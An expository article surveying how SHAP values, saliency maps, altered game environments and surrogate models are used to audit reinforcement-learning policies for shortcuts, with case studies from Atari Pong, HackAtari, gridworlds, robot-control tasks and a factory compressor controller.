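They also trained agents without any information about the enemy. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the enemy's in a game to 21, and random play scores −20.7. Agents trained without enemy features averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for agents trained with them, and could also play when the enemy was hidden. The researchers had also removed some other features, such as colours, so the enemy features were not the only difference between the two groups. Still, the result shows that an agent can play Pong well without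 seeing the enemy, by hitting steep shots that are hard to return.

### Is a hidden opponent just an unfamiliar picture?

Training on normal Pong never includes a screen without an opponent, so the agent's network might respond erratically to one even if it normally tracks the ball. Marginal SHAP values have the same problem when their calculation combines feature values that never occur together in play.

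A version of Pong in which the enemy stays visible but sometimes stops moving partly answers this. The enemy stays at its last height while the ball travels towards the agent, then plays normally while the ball travels back. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used this version to test agents from six training methods, all of which had trained only on the original game.

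| Training method | Original Pong | Enemy stops moving |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

If random play scores −20.7 in both versions, the PPO agent lost about 85% of its advantage over random play, and the IMPALA agent lost about 10%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and updating the policy may explain the difference, but they did not isolate the cause.

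The modified game is no harder than the original. In a study with about 130 people, participants practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a modified version. Average scores were higher on the modified version in 13 of the games, including Pong. Blüml and colleagues stress that the modified games are not harder because, if they were, a drop in an agent's score could just mean that the agent adapts poorly. The IMPALA agent's result also shows that a network trained only on normal Pong can cope with the change.

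The test does not fully answer the objection. Every object looks normal, but a ball at the top with an enemy stuck at the bottom is still a rare combination. The agent may place its paddle according to the enemy's height, or it may track the ball but make errors when the ball and enemy are at different heights. Recording where the paddle goes would help to separate these explanations. It should move towards the enemy's height in the first case, but need not in the second.

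Under both explanations, the enemy's position influences the agent when it shouldn't. For any given path of the ball towards the agent, the modification changes only the enemy's position, so any difference in the agent's response must come from that change. The explanations matter more for the claim that the agent ignores the ball, which the scores alone cannot establish.

### Would SHAP values have revealed the shortcut?

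The maps in the Pong case were not SHAP values, so their failure is weak evidence about SHAP applied to a policy with named features. If the policy ignored the ball, the ball's marginal SHAP value would be zero, which would be an obvious warning. Conditional SHAP values would hide the problem by splitting the credit almost equally between the correlated features, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99.

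A policy that used both heights would be harder to judge, because a good player might look at the enemy's position to decide where to aim. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) notes that the maps of the Pong agents encourage this interpretation, and a SHAP ranking with the ball and the enemy near the top would too. A dependence plot might help, since a policy that is aiming should respond to the enemy mainly when the ball is about to reach its paddle, whereas a policy that uses the enemy as a stand-in for the ball should respond throughout the ball's flight.

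For a policy that sees images, the auditor could treat the two paddles and the ball as three features and paint over the absent ones, which would give only eight coalitions to evaluate. In one of them, the agent sees its own paddle and the ball but no enemy, as in the hidden-enemy game. SHAP would measure how the action changes in that one frame. The intervention test is still needed to measure how such changes add up over a whole match, because a small change in the action can be harmless or can lose the agent a point.

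Object-level SHAP would therefore probably have raised suspicion about the enemy paddle, especially with marginal values. This is a prediction, because Delfosse and colleagues did not compute SHAP values. An auditor would still have needed the modified game to find out whether the dependence mattered.

### Simplified versions of other games

Blüml and colleagues extended the HackAtari collection to more than 224 variations of 33 games. They tested agents on 17 of the games, with one to four variations each, running 30 episodes per configuration. Most variations make the game easier or change only its appearance.

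| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

The most striking result is from Freeway, where the player only has to walk a chicken across a road. The DQN agent never got across when the cars were stationary. Even IMPALA's scores fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Agents that work from lists of objects coped well with colour changes but still did badly on most gameplay changes. The tree-based agents lost the least performance, about 20% overall.

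Blüml and colleagues interpret these drops as evidence that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The drops show that the policies are brittle, but the causes probably differ. An agent that fails when the ball turns red may have been tracking the ball and no longer recognize it. In Kangaroo, an agent that earns its points by punching monkeys can't earn them once the monkeys are removed, so its score would collapse even if it had used only meaningful features. That failure suggests a problem with the reward rather than reliance on a misleading cue. To identify a shortcut, a test has to break one correlation and leave the rest of the game unchanged, as stopping the enemy in Pong does.

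The paper also claims that altering the environment is the only way to demonstrate these agents' reliance on shortcuts. This is reasonable for agents that see images, given the poor record of importance maps, but too strong as a general rule. Delfosse and colleagues noticed the Pong shortcut by reading a decision tree and altered the game afterwards to confirm it. Without the tree, they would have had little reason to hide the enemy. Altering the environment also tests only the correlations that somebody thinks to break.

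*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to get a readable policy, which is to train a decision tree to imitate a neural network and then convert the tree into a short Python program. On 6 of 8 Atari games, programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks they imitated. Such a program shows how an input affects the action, which an importance map does not. But like any surrogate, the program may rely on the enemy's height where the network relies on the ball's, or the reverse. The auditor would have to run both in the altered game to know whether the network uses the same shortcut as the program.

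Dillies and colleagues tried to find out which correlations are causal by reconstructing the game's rules. They point out that giving an agent a list of objects does not break the link between the ball and the enemy. Their tool, COMET, records the console's memory during play, finds the memory values that determine each object's position, and searches for equations that predict how those values change. A language model then labels the variables. With the labeled equations, an auditor could see that the ball's position drives the enemy's and would know which link to break.

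COMET's own equation for the enemy's speed relied on the correlation. It copied the ball's vertical speed because the two speeds matched nearly all the time in the single game of about 8,000 steps that COMET analyzed. The enemy actually moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. In Freeway, COMET included a memory value in its equation for a car's speed only because the value stayed at −1 throughout play, and changing the value had no effect on the car. Dillies and colleagues propose that the tool intervene on variables to catch such errors. They present extracted models for these two games but no agents trained with them, so whether such models lead to sounder policies remains untested.

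### Turning a saliency map into a prediction

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers had checked their interpretations of saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. In 40 of the claims, the researchers used the map to explain what the agent had learned. The researchers supported only three claims with further evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps from other runs of the game. Some claims were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

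To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. The researcher then changes the positions or other values of the relevant objects, while keeping them meaningful in the game, and checks whether the result fits the claim. Atrey and colleagues tested one agent on each of two games in Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object.

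The best-known claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, and the maps highlight the tunnel. If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the researchers shift the bricks sideways. The highlight faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent may have learned about tunnels only where it usually digs them, or the highlight may have depended more on the location than on the tunnel.

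In Amidar, the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent was using the score to track its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned different rewards under each change, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

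This result only partly undermines attribution. The maps highlighted the score, which did matter, because changing it affected play. But they could not show what the agent used the score for or how much harm a wrong score would do.

The last claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies. It came from watching the videos, where enemies seemed more salient when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, distance and saliency had a clear statistical relationship for only two of the five enemies. One was more salient when it was close, and the other when it was far away. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations between distance and saliency were all between −0.06 and 0.04.

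These tests used three kinds of saliency map and no SHAP values. A SHAP audit of named features avoids having to guess what a patch of pixels represents, but an auditor can still jump from "the score has high importance" to "the agent navigates by the score". Atrey and colleagues expected a salient object to stay salient after it moved, whereas a SHAP value changes with the feature's value. An auditor using SHAP should therefore predict the policy's actions or return rather than the attribution.

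### Comparing policies trained on different features

When a policy fails in an altered environment, the alteration may have made the task impossible. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) checks for this by running other policies in the same environment, each trained on a different subset of the features. If they all fail, the task has probably become too hard. If a policy trained without a certain feature succeeds, the audited policy's use of that feature is a likely cause of its failure.

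The method first selects critical states, where the value function is higher than in any state the agent could reach next. These states usually come just before a large reward. It then trains one network to represent many policies. In each training episode, the method picks a random subset of features, hides the rest, and gives the network an input that marks which features are visible.

The method creates altered environments by changing the value of one feature in a critical state. It keeps only alterations that lead to unfamiliar states. A state that occurs $n$ times in the recorded episodes has a novelty of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a state that never occurs has a novelty of 1. Gajcin and Dusparic required a novelty above 0.9, so only states recorded once or not at all qualify. The method then runs the audited policy and the alternatives for a few steps and flags the critical state if an alternative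 earns a much higher return.

The method was tested on two gridworlds with planted shortcuts. In one, a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination, and a description of the passenger usually indicates the destination. Scrambling the destination during training forced one policy to rely on the description. For this policy, the method found 16 critical states and flagged 4 of them, one for each place where the taxi could drop a passenger off. It flagged none of the pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet. A second policy, which used the destination once the passenger was on board, produced no flags.

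In the other gridworld, a car follows another vehicle through a traffic light. The faulty policy ignored the light and copied the vehicle in front. The method flagged one of the two critical states, the one at the light, because the policy drove through on red when the vehicle in front did. A policy whose input included the light but not the other vehicle's action stopped correctly.

These results show that the comparison can work, but the conditions were favourable. The taxi's 5 features give 32 possible subsets, and Gajcin and Dusparic trained on only 4 of them, including the one that solved the problem. They also checked parts of the output by hand and describe the work as exploratory. With 20 features there would be over a million subsets, but a SHAP audit could make the search manageable by suggesting which few features to leave out.

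### A procedure for testing an attribution

The procedure below combines these ideas with the earlier results on correlated features, but no published study has tested it as a whole. The example is a Pong policy that receives the heights and speeds of the ball and both paddles as numbers.

Before computing any SHAP values, the auditor writes down the features a sound policy should use. For Pong, these are the agent's paddle, the ball's position and speed, and possibly the enemy as an aid to aiming. The auditor also writes down a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as "if the enemy stops following the ball, the policy will still return most shots". Doing this first makes it harder to invent a justification for whatever the SHAP ranking shows.

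As a control, the auditor next trains the policy with added inputs that contain pure noise. Neural networks tend to give every input some influence, so the global importance of the noise shows how much importance a useless feature can receive. One noise input is not enough, because if ten real features were just as useless, at least one of them would outrank it about 91% of the time. With 19 noise inputs, any particular useless feature would outrank them all only once in 20 audits. The noise should vary about as much, and change about as smoothly over time, as the real features.

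The auditor then groups features that describe the same thing. Suppose a linear policy has four nearly identical inputs for the enemy's height, each with a coefficient of 0.2, and one input for the ball's height, with a coefficient of 0.3. If all five inputs are 1 above their averages, the marginal SHAP values are 0.2 for each enemy input and 0.3 for the ball, so the ball ranks first. Treating the four enemy inputs as a single player in the Shapley calculation gives the enemy a value of 0.8 and ranks it above the ball. The auditor must keep the ball and the enemy in separate groups, even if they are strongly correlated, because the audit is meant to find out which of them the policy uses.

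With the groups fixed, the auditor computes both marginal and conditional SHAP values, using background data in which every group varies. Differences between the two can be informative:

| | Conditional value is large | Conditional value is near zero |
|---|---|---|
| **Marginal value is large** | The policy responds to the feature, and the feature helps predict its actions | The policy responds to the feature, but a correlated feature cancels the effect in normal play |
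| **Marginal value is near zero** | The policy probably ignores the feature, which still helps predict its actions | The policy probably ignores the feature, or the feature hardly varied |

The top-right case is easy to miss. Suppose a policy outputs the enemy's height minus the ball's. If both standardised heights equal 1 and their correlation is 0.996, the marginal values are 1 and −1, but the conditional values are only 0.004 and −0.004. The two effects cancel in normal play and would affect the output only if the enemy stopped following the ball.

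If the enemy has a large marginal value, the next step is to break its correlation with the ball. The auditor can freeze the enemy or move it along a path recorded in a different match, which keeps its movements natural but unrelated to the current ball. Changing the game is better than overwriting the policy's inputs, because the consequences of each action then carry into later states. The auditor should record the position of the agent's paddle as well as the score. The paddle will tend to line up with the enemy's replayed path if the policy follows the enemy, and with the ball if it follows the ball. If the paddle lines up with neither, the unfamiliar combination may have disrupted the policy's behavior.

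The auditor measures the return over enough episodes to distinguish a real drop from chance. If scores vary from match to match with a standard deviation of 6 points, an auditor who runs 30 matches in each version can reliably detect only differences of more than about 3 points. That is enough for a fall from 18 to −15, but a mild dependence could go unnoticed. A second change of similar size, such as altering a score display that the policy receives but should not need, helps show whether the policy fails no matter what is changed.

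Last, the auditor retrains the policy without the suspect features and runs the old and new policies in both versions of the game. If the new policy does as well as the old one in normal play and much better in the altered game, the features were an unnecessary shortcut. If both fail in the altered game, the alteration may have made it too hard, or the new policy may have found another shortcut. If the new policy does worse in normal play, the features probably also carried useful information. Policies trained the same way can differ by chance, so the comparison needs several training runs with the features and several without them.

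Permanently removing a feature is not always the right fix. In the traffic gridworld, a policy that cannot see what the vehicle in front is doing stops at red lights but risks hitting that vehicle elsewhere. Gajcin and Dusparic kept the feature, scrambled it only at red lights, and trained the corrected policy with a vehicle in front that sometimes broke the traffic rules.

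## Measurements of how accurate SHAP values are for policies

The testing procedure above uses SHAP values to choose which features to test, so errors in those values can lead the auditor to test the wrong features. An estimate may be far from the true Shapley value, or it may change when the auditor reruns the software or retrains the agent. Even an exact and stable value may be a poor guide to whether the agent needs the feature to earn its return. Researchers have measured estimation error and the link between SHAP values and return on reinforcement-learning policies, but most of the evidence on stability comes from other kinds of model.

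### How much background data KernelSHAP needs

Engelhardt and colleagues measured KernelSHAP's error on six simulated control tasks. In LunarLander, the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft, and in the other five tasks it applies torque to a robot's joints to move it forward quickly. For each task, they computed SHAP values for 1,000 states using between 1 and 100 background rows, and compared them with values computed from 1,000 background rows. They divided all values by the standard deviation of the action, so an error of 0.05 is 5% of the action's normal variation.

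The errors below are for 100 background rows and come from the curves they fitted to their measurements.

| Task | Features | Action dimensions | Error with random rows | Error with clustered rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
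| Ant | 27 | 8 | 0.030 | 0.017 |

With random rows, the error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of rows, as it does for any average of $N$ independent draws. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rows. With clustering, the error was smaller and usually fell faster. Clustering the rows took tens of seconds at most, while computing the SHAP values could take hours, so Engelhardt and colleagues recommend clustering.

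They were surprised by how few rows were enough, even for Ant with its 27 features. They consider five rows sufficient because the error is then well below the standard deviation of the SHAP values. This standard is lenient for an audit because it allows errors larger than the SHAP values of minor features, and a shortcut may be one of those features.

Global importance is less sensitive to this kind of error than individual SHAP values. In the paddle example, suppose the enemy's height follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The mean height in 100 random background rows will typically be off by about 1. Since the policy's coefficient for the enemy's height is 0.8, this shifts that feature's SHAP value by about 0.8 in every state. But the shift makes some values larger in size and others smaller, so the global importance changes by only about 0.5%.

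The reference values came from the same 10 recorded episodes as the smaller samples, so the experiment shows how quickly the estimates converge, not whether those episodes were suitable background data. For example, a feature that never varied in those episodes would have a measured error of zero.

### Rerunning the software on the same model

Small numerical errors can still change a ranking if several features have similar SHAP values. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* on classifiers trained on four tabular datasets about people, such as loan applicants. They explained each case five times with the same model, drawing a new set of 100 background rows each time.

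For one type of neural network, they identified the feature with the highest average importance for each case and counted how many runs ranked it first. It ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs on two small datasets, but in only 70% on a large credit dataset, where two runs gave different top features 43% of the time. The numerical differences between runs were small by the paper's standard, so an average error like the one Engelhardt and colleagues measured could be low even when the top feature changes. Explanations could also be unstable when the network's prediction was highly confident.

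Each of these rankings explains one decision, and a global ranking over 1,000 states should be more stable. But auditors also examine single decisions, especially strange ones. For those, they should run KernelSHAP several times and report how much the ranking changes.

Hwang and colleagues also found that clustering made repeated runs agree much better but, on the credit data, made the SHAP values less accurate. They were three to eight times further from the values computed with the full background than those computed with random rows. This can happen, for example, if a policy outputs the square of a height and the background heights are −1 and 1. The average output is 1, so in a state where the height is 1, its SHAP value is 0. If clustering replaces the two rows with their centre, 0, the SHAP value becomes 1 on every run.

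Engelhardt and colleagues may have avoided this problem because their policies respond fairly smoothly to their inputs, but they also used a reference of 1,000 rows instead of all 10,000. An auditor can check for the problem by computing SHAP values for a few states with the full background and comparing them with the values from the clustered background.

### Training a network to estimate Shapley values

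KernelSHAP repeats its computation for every state. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2025) presented FastSVERL, which instead trains neural networks that can then explain any state almost immediately. FastSVERL estimates conditional values, using SVERL's definitions of behaviour, outcome and prediction.

To explain behaviour, it first trains a network to estimate the payoff of every coalition. The network receives a state with some features masked and predicts the policy's probability of each action. Many states look identical once features are masked, so the network cannot predict these probabilities exactly. Its squared error is lowest when it predicts the average over all states that match on the unmasked features, which is the conditional payoff.

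A second network, $\hat\phi$, takes a state and an action and outputs one value per feature. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\Bigl(\tilde\pi_s^a(C)-\tilde\pi_s^a(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a;\theta)\Bigr)^2\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and the average runs over visited states, actions and coalitions $C$. This is KernelSHAP's regression, solved for all states at once, and it draws coalitions in proportion to the same kernel weights. Because nothing forces the network's values to add up to the right total, FastSVERL divides any remainder equally among the features.

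Estimating outcome values requires another network, which predicts the return when the agent cannot observe some features in a single state. Without it, the auditor would have to solve a separate learning problem for every combination of state and coalition of features.

Beechey and Şimşek compared the results with exact values in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared errors of the payoffs and outcome values were all below 0.01. For a payoff that is a probability, a mean squared error of 0.01 would mean a typical error of 0.1. A dominant feature would still be identifiable with an error of that size, but the error is ten times the 0.01 difference that separated the sound paddle policy from the faulty one when their two features had a correlation of 0.99. Errors also accumulated, so networks trained on another network's estimates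 were less accurate than those trained on exact values.

FastSVERL's main advantage is that it needs relatively little computation in large problems. Its largest test was a version of Mastermind with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. The payoff network needed about 1.2 million training updates and the Shapley network about 0.7 million, roughly the same as for a version with 24 features and 43 million states. Nobody can compute exact values for games of this size, so FastSVERL's accuracy there is unknown. The Shapley network's training error was low, but this shows only that it matched the payoff network's estimates, which could be wrong.

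Sometimes an auditor cannot run the agent again and has only recordings from earlier in its training, when it behaved differently. FastSVERL then multiplies the error on each recorded state by

$$\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy under examination and $\pi_t$ is the policy that took action $a_t$ at the time. If the current policy would take that action with probability 0.6 and the old one took it with probability 0.2, the state counts three times as much. In the small Mastermind game, this weighting reduced the error but did not make old recordings as good as new ones. It cannot help with states that the old policies never visited.

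The explanation networks can also learn alongside the agent, so an auditor can follow the explanations during training. This could help the auditor find when a policy starts to rely on a suspicious feature. Beechey and Şimşek tried between 1 and 50 updates of the explanation networks for each update of the policy. With 1 or 2 updates, the error rose sharply when the agent suddenly improved, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low throughout.

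A variant omits the payoff network. Each time it needs a payoff, it picks one state that matches the known features and uses the policy's action probability there. Individual payoffs are very noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small game, this variant halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact payoffs. The method needs other states that match the known features, and these are hard to find when features are continuous. Beechey and Şimşek say that estimating how often an agent visits each state is a key challenge for continuous problems in general.

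Even perfect estimates of conditional values would not solve the problem of correlated features in a shortcut audit.

### Do retrained agents get the same ranking?

No published work seems to have measured how often reinforcement-learning agents that differ only in their random seed receive the same SHAP ranking. The closest evidence comes from Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate an optimal taxi driver, which had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Using a program that works out every state a policy can reach, they confirmed that 82 of the networks behaved identically.

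They then ranked the taxi's 10 features for each network, using gradients instead of SHAP. The paper lists 21 networks that shared their exact ranking with at least one other, so the remaining 61 apparently each had a unique ranking. But matching all 10 positions is a strict test. All 21 listed networks had the same feature in first place and the same one in fifth, with the fuel level and the taxi's two coordinates in second to fourth place. They differed in the order of those three and of the five least important features.

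SHAP might rank these features differently. The top feature in all 21 rankings was a variable called "done". If it marks the end of an episode, as its name suggests, it has the same value in every state where the taxi still has a decision to make, so its SHAP value in those states would be zero.

The hidden differences between the networks affected their performance when the task changed. Gross and colleagues took five networks that behaved identically on a five-job task and tested them on a seven-job task. One always succeeded, one succeeded 94% of the time, one succeeded 18% of the time, and two never succeeded. This shows that an auditor cannot assume a retrained policy is safe just because it behaves like one that has passed an audit. The experiment did not test whether the rankings could have predicted which networks would fail.

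For supervised models, SHAP rankings can be quite stable. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) compared them across random seeds for models trained on elite football data. The average rank correlation was 0.99 for random forests and 0.91 for neural networks. Rankings may well agree less across reinforcement-learning agents, because each agent collects its own training data, and an early difference in behaviour can change what it learns later.

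Comparisons between training algorithms give mixed results. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied SHAP to agents' value estimates in a simple model of the climate and the economy. For the economic output variable, agents trained with A2C and PPO showed opposite patterns. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) found that vertical velocity ranked first for all three of their LunarLander agents, trained with DQN, A2C and PPO. Three random rankings of the 8 features would agree on the top feature only once in 64 times. Two of these agents were weaker than the third, so a sensible feature at the top of the ranking does not show that an agent is competent.

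SHAP rankings of features also change during training. Bezold and colleagues computed SHAP values for their compressor controller after only five training iterations. The level of one compressor ranked first, ahead of the pressure and the demand forecast, which ranked highest once training was complete. They warn against interpreting a poorly trained agent's attributions, because these may reflect noise or the agent's random initial weights. The change in ranking also shows that the final ranking depends on what the controller learned.

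### Does hiding an important feature lower the return?

Engelhardt and colleagues also tested whether global importance predicts how much an agent's return depends on a feature. They hid one feature at a time by replacing it with its average value, then ran the agent for 100 episodes. If importance predicted this well, hiding the most important features would lower the return the most, and the correlation between importance and the remaining return would be close to −1.

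| Task | Return with all features | Correlation between importance and remaining return |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 354 | −0.909 |
| LunarLander | 279 | −0.829 |
| Walker2d | 4,470 | −0.687 |
| Ant | 5,967 | −0.557 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,098 | −0.530 |
| Hopper | 3,660 | −0.036 |

The relationship was strong in the two simplest tasks, although each correlation is based on only eight features. In HalfCheetah, importance accounted for just 28% of the variation in the remaining return. Many features with low importance caused larger losses than features with high importance.

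In the Hopper task, which uses a one-legged robot, a feature's importance predicted almost nothing about the loss from hiding it. Hiding any feature lowered the return drastically and by nearly the same amount. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that this happens in tasks where small errors lead to sudden, irreversible failure. Unlike a swimming robot, a hopping one can fall over. Videos from the other tasks support this explanation. When hiding a low-importance feature caused a large loss, the robot had usually fallen over or moved outside the permitted range, which ended the episode. SHAP measures how much a feature changes the action, and even a small change can make a robot fall.

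Engelhardt and colleagues then checked whether the task requires all of Hopper's features. They trained new agents, each without one of the features. Most of these agents earned a return of around 3,000 or more, except those without the thigh angle, the torso angle, or the foot's rotation speed. None matched the original agent. Most features were therefore essential to the original agent but not to the task. Because of cases like this, the testing procedure ends by retraining the policy without the suspect features.

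When the researchers hid several features that had each mattered little individually, the agent often failed completely. One possible reason is that some features were redundant, and an agent may still work without either of two similar features but not without both. An auditor who wants to simplify a policy by removing all its low-ranked features should therefore test removing them together.

An average return can also hide failures. Without the angle of the front tip in its observations, the Swimmer agent did very well in some episodes and came to a standstill in others. Its observations still included the tip's angular velocity, but that is zero at both ends of the stroke, so it didn't indicate which end the tip had reached. Plotting the returns of individual episodes reveals the split between good and stalled episodes.

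This experiment does not distinguish shortcuts from legitimate features, because hiding either can lower the return in the training environment. It also measures a feature's importance over whole episodes, so it does not show when the policy depends on that feature most. Jumps in the feature's SHAP value do not show this either, because they may only follow jumps in the action, as in the Swimmer plot. Hiding the feature for a short part of the episode would be a more direct test.

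### Copying a policy into a simpler model

Two related studies combine SHAP with surrogates. In one, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used SHAP values to choose the surrogate's training data. They computed SHAP values for each recorded state and grouped states with similar values into as many clusters as there were actions. For each pair of clusters, they picked a state about equally far from both centres, where the policy should be close to switching between actions. They then ran the policy on that state to see which action it selected.

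This produced very little training data. The Atari game Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, and Road Runner has 18 actions and 153 pairs. The researchers trained surrogates (decision trees and two kinds of regression) on these states and measured their fidelity, the share of states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action. One surrogate had a fidelity of 82.9% but played badly, while another had a fidelity of only 54.7% and outscored the policy it copied.

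ReShap, the 2026 successor, trains its surrogates on every state recorded over 1,000 episodes. It uses SHAP values only to explain the policy and no longer to choose training states, so the quality of its surrogates is not evidence that its SHAP values are accurate.

In the two Atari games, ReShap's decision trees earned between 98.9% and 102.7% of the return of the DQN and PPO policies they copied. In LunarLander, they earned between 45.6% and 81.8%. Linear regression did worst, and in LunarLander it crashed the spacecraft. It treats the action codes as quantities, although here they are only labels for separate actions.

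Fidelity again predicted return poorly. For the DQN agent in LunarLander, a decision tree agreed with the policy in 78% of states and earned 45.6% of its return, while logistic regression agreed in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of its return. Qian, Guo and Zhao therefore treat return as the main measure of a surrogate's quality. For an audit, however, a surrogate that earns nearly twice the policy's return is a bad copy, because it must act differently. Even a fidelity of 78% means the surrogate chooses a different action in more than one state in five, and those may be the states where the policy uses a shortcut.

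ReShap's A2C agent for Ms. Pac-Man took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, and its agent for Road Runner did so in all 278,159. Every surrogate copied these agents perfectly, and all the SHAP values were negligible. This is correct for a policy that does not respond to its inputs, because SHAP puts a constant output entirely into the average, $\phi_0$, as it does with the constant tendency to go right in CoinRun.

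An auditor could still mistake such a result for a meaningful ranking, because a bar chart scaled to fit the data shows tall and short bars even if all the values are close to zero. The 2025 study identified feature 11 as one of the most important for its A2C agent in Ms. Pac-Man. This may not contradict ReShap, since neither paper reports whether the agents were the same. Before reading any ranking, an auditor should check how often the policy takes each action and how large the SHAP values are compared with the output. A policy that always takes one action may also be hacking its reward, and SHAP would credit no feature for it.

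## Reports from medicine, industry and control engineering

Engineers and doctors who apply SHAP to a policy for a real task have no planted shortcut to look for and no exact Shapley values to check their results against. Their reports show how people use SHAP in practice, but a sensible-looking feature ranking is weak evidence that a policy is sound unless a faulty policy would probably have produced a different ranking.

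### Early uses in traffic, power grids and machinery

*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) describes two studies that used SHAP to explain policies for traffic lights. In one, the researchers compared their policy with lights that change on a fixed cycle, which tests how well the policy manages traffic but not whether the SHAP values correctly identify what it responds to. *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations* (2024) mentions a policy for power-grid emergencies, which researchers interpreted with a "deep explainer", probably DeepSHAP. The paper adds that explanations of such controllers were still mostly missing.

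In a 2020 study included in Saulières's survey, Wang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on a policy that controls a machine and plotted each feature's importance over an episode. Saulières counted 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, of which only 55 compared their explanation method with a different one.

### The compressed-air controller

In December 2025, Bezold and colleagues presented a controller that sets the output of air compressors for a tool factory. They trained the policy in a simulation they built from about two weeks of factory measurements. The full system has one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors. The policy receives the tank pressure, the current level of each compressor and a forecast of air demand. The forecast covers one, three or five 5-second steps, depending on the version. A fourth, simpler version has a single compressor and a one-step forecast.

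Bezold and colleagues tested the policy on demand recorded in the factory. On a representative day, it used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller, because it kept the pressure lower.

When describing their method, they say that pressure and the short-term forecast are typically the dominant features. They do not say which feature ranking would have counted against the controller. For the SHAP analysis, they generated 1,024 random background states and explained the sum of the commands to all the compressors for 120 other states.

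Pressure had the highest global importance in all four versions. The first forecast value came second in all but the version with three compressors and a three-step forecast, where the level of compressor 1 ranked above it. Measured by gradients, the forecast ranked above all the compressor levels in that version.

In the dependence plots for the version with three compressors and a one-step forecast, pressure had a nearly linear effect on total output, raising it when low and lowering it when high. The forecast had the opposite slope, so the controller produced more air when forecast demand was higher. The compressor levels had small, noisy effects. When the fixed-speed compressor was off, its level tended to lower the total output, which Bezold and colleagues found counterintuitive. They suggest that even its minimum output might be too much when demand is low, but advise caution about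 this explanation.

The analysis of single decisions combined minimum, nominal and maximum pressure with forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% of full demand. Minimum pressure pushed strongly towards more output, and maximum pressure towards less. A forecast of zero demand lowered the output, and a forecast of full demand raised it.

They also tested the policy directly by holding the pressure at one of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raising the forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. With one compressor, the command rose smoothly. With three, it rose in steps, as if the policy were switching on one machine after another. This test gives better evidence than the attributions do that the policy responds to demand in the right direction. But it only overwrote the policy's inputs, so it did not show how wrong information would affect the pressure over time.

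The choice of output may partly explain why the compressor levels seemed unimportant. Suppose that when compressor 1 is already running, the policy raises the command to compressor 1 by 0.3 and lowers the command to compressor 2 by 0.3. The total stays the same, so the level of compressor 1 gets a SHAP value of zero, although it determines which compressor does the work. Separate SHAP values for each command would show this. The policy also has a memory that carries information from earlier time steps, and SHAP values for isolated random states cannot attribute anything to that memory.

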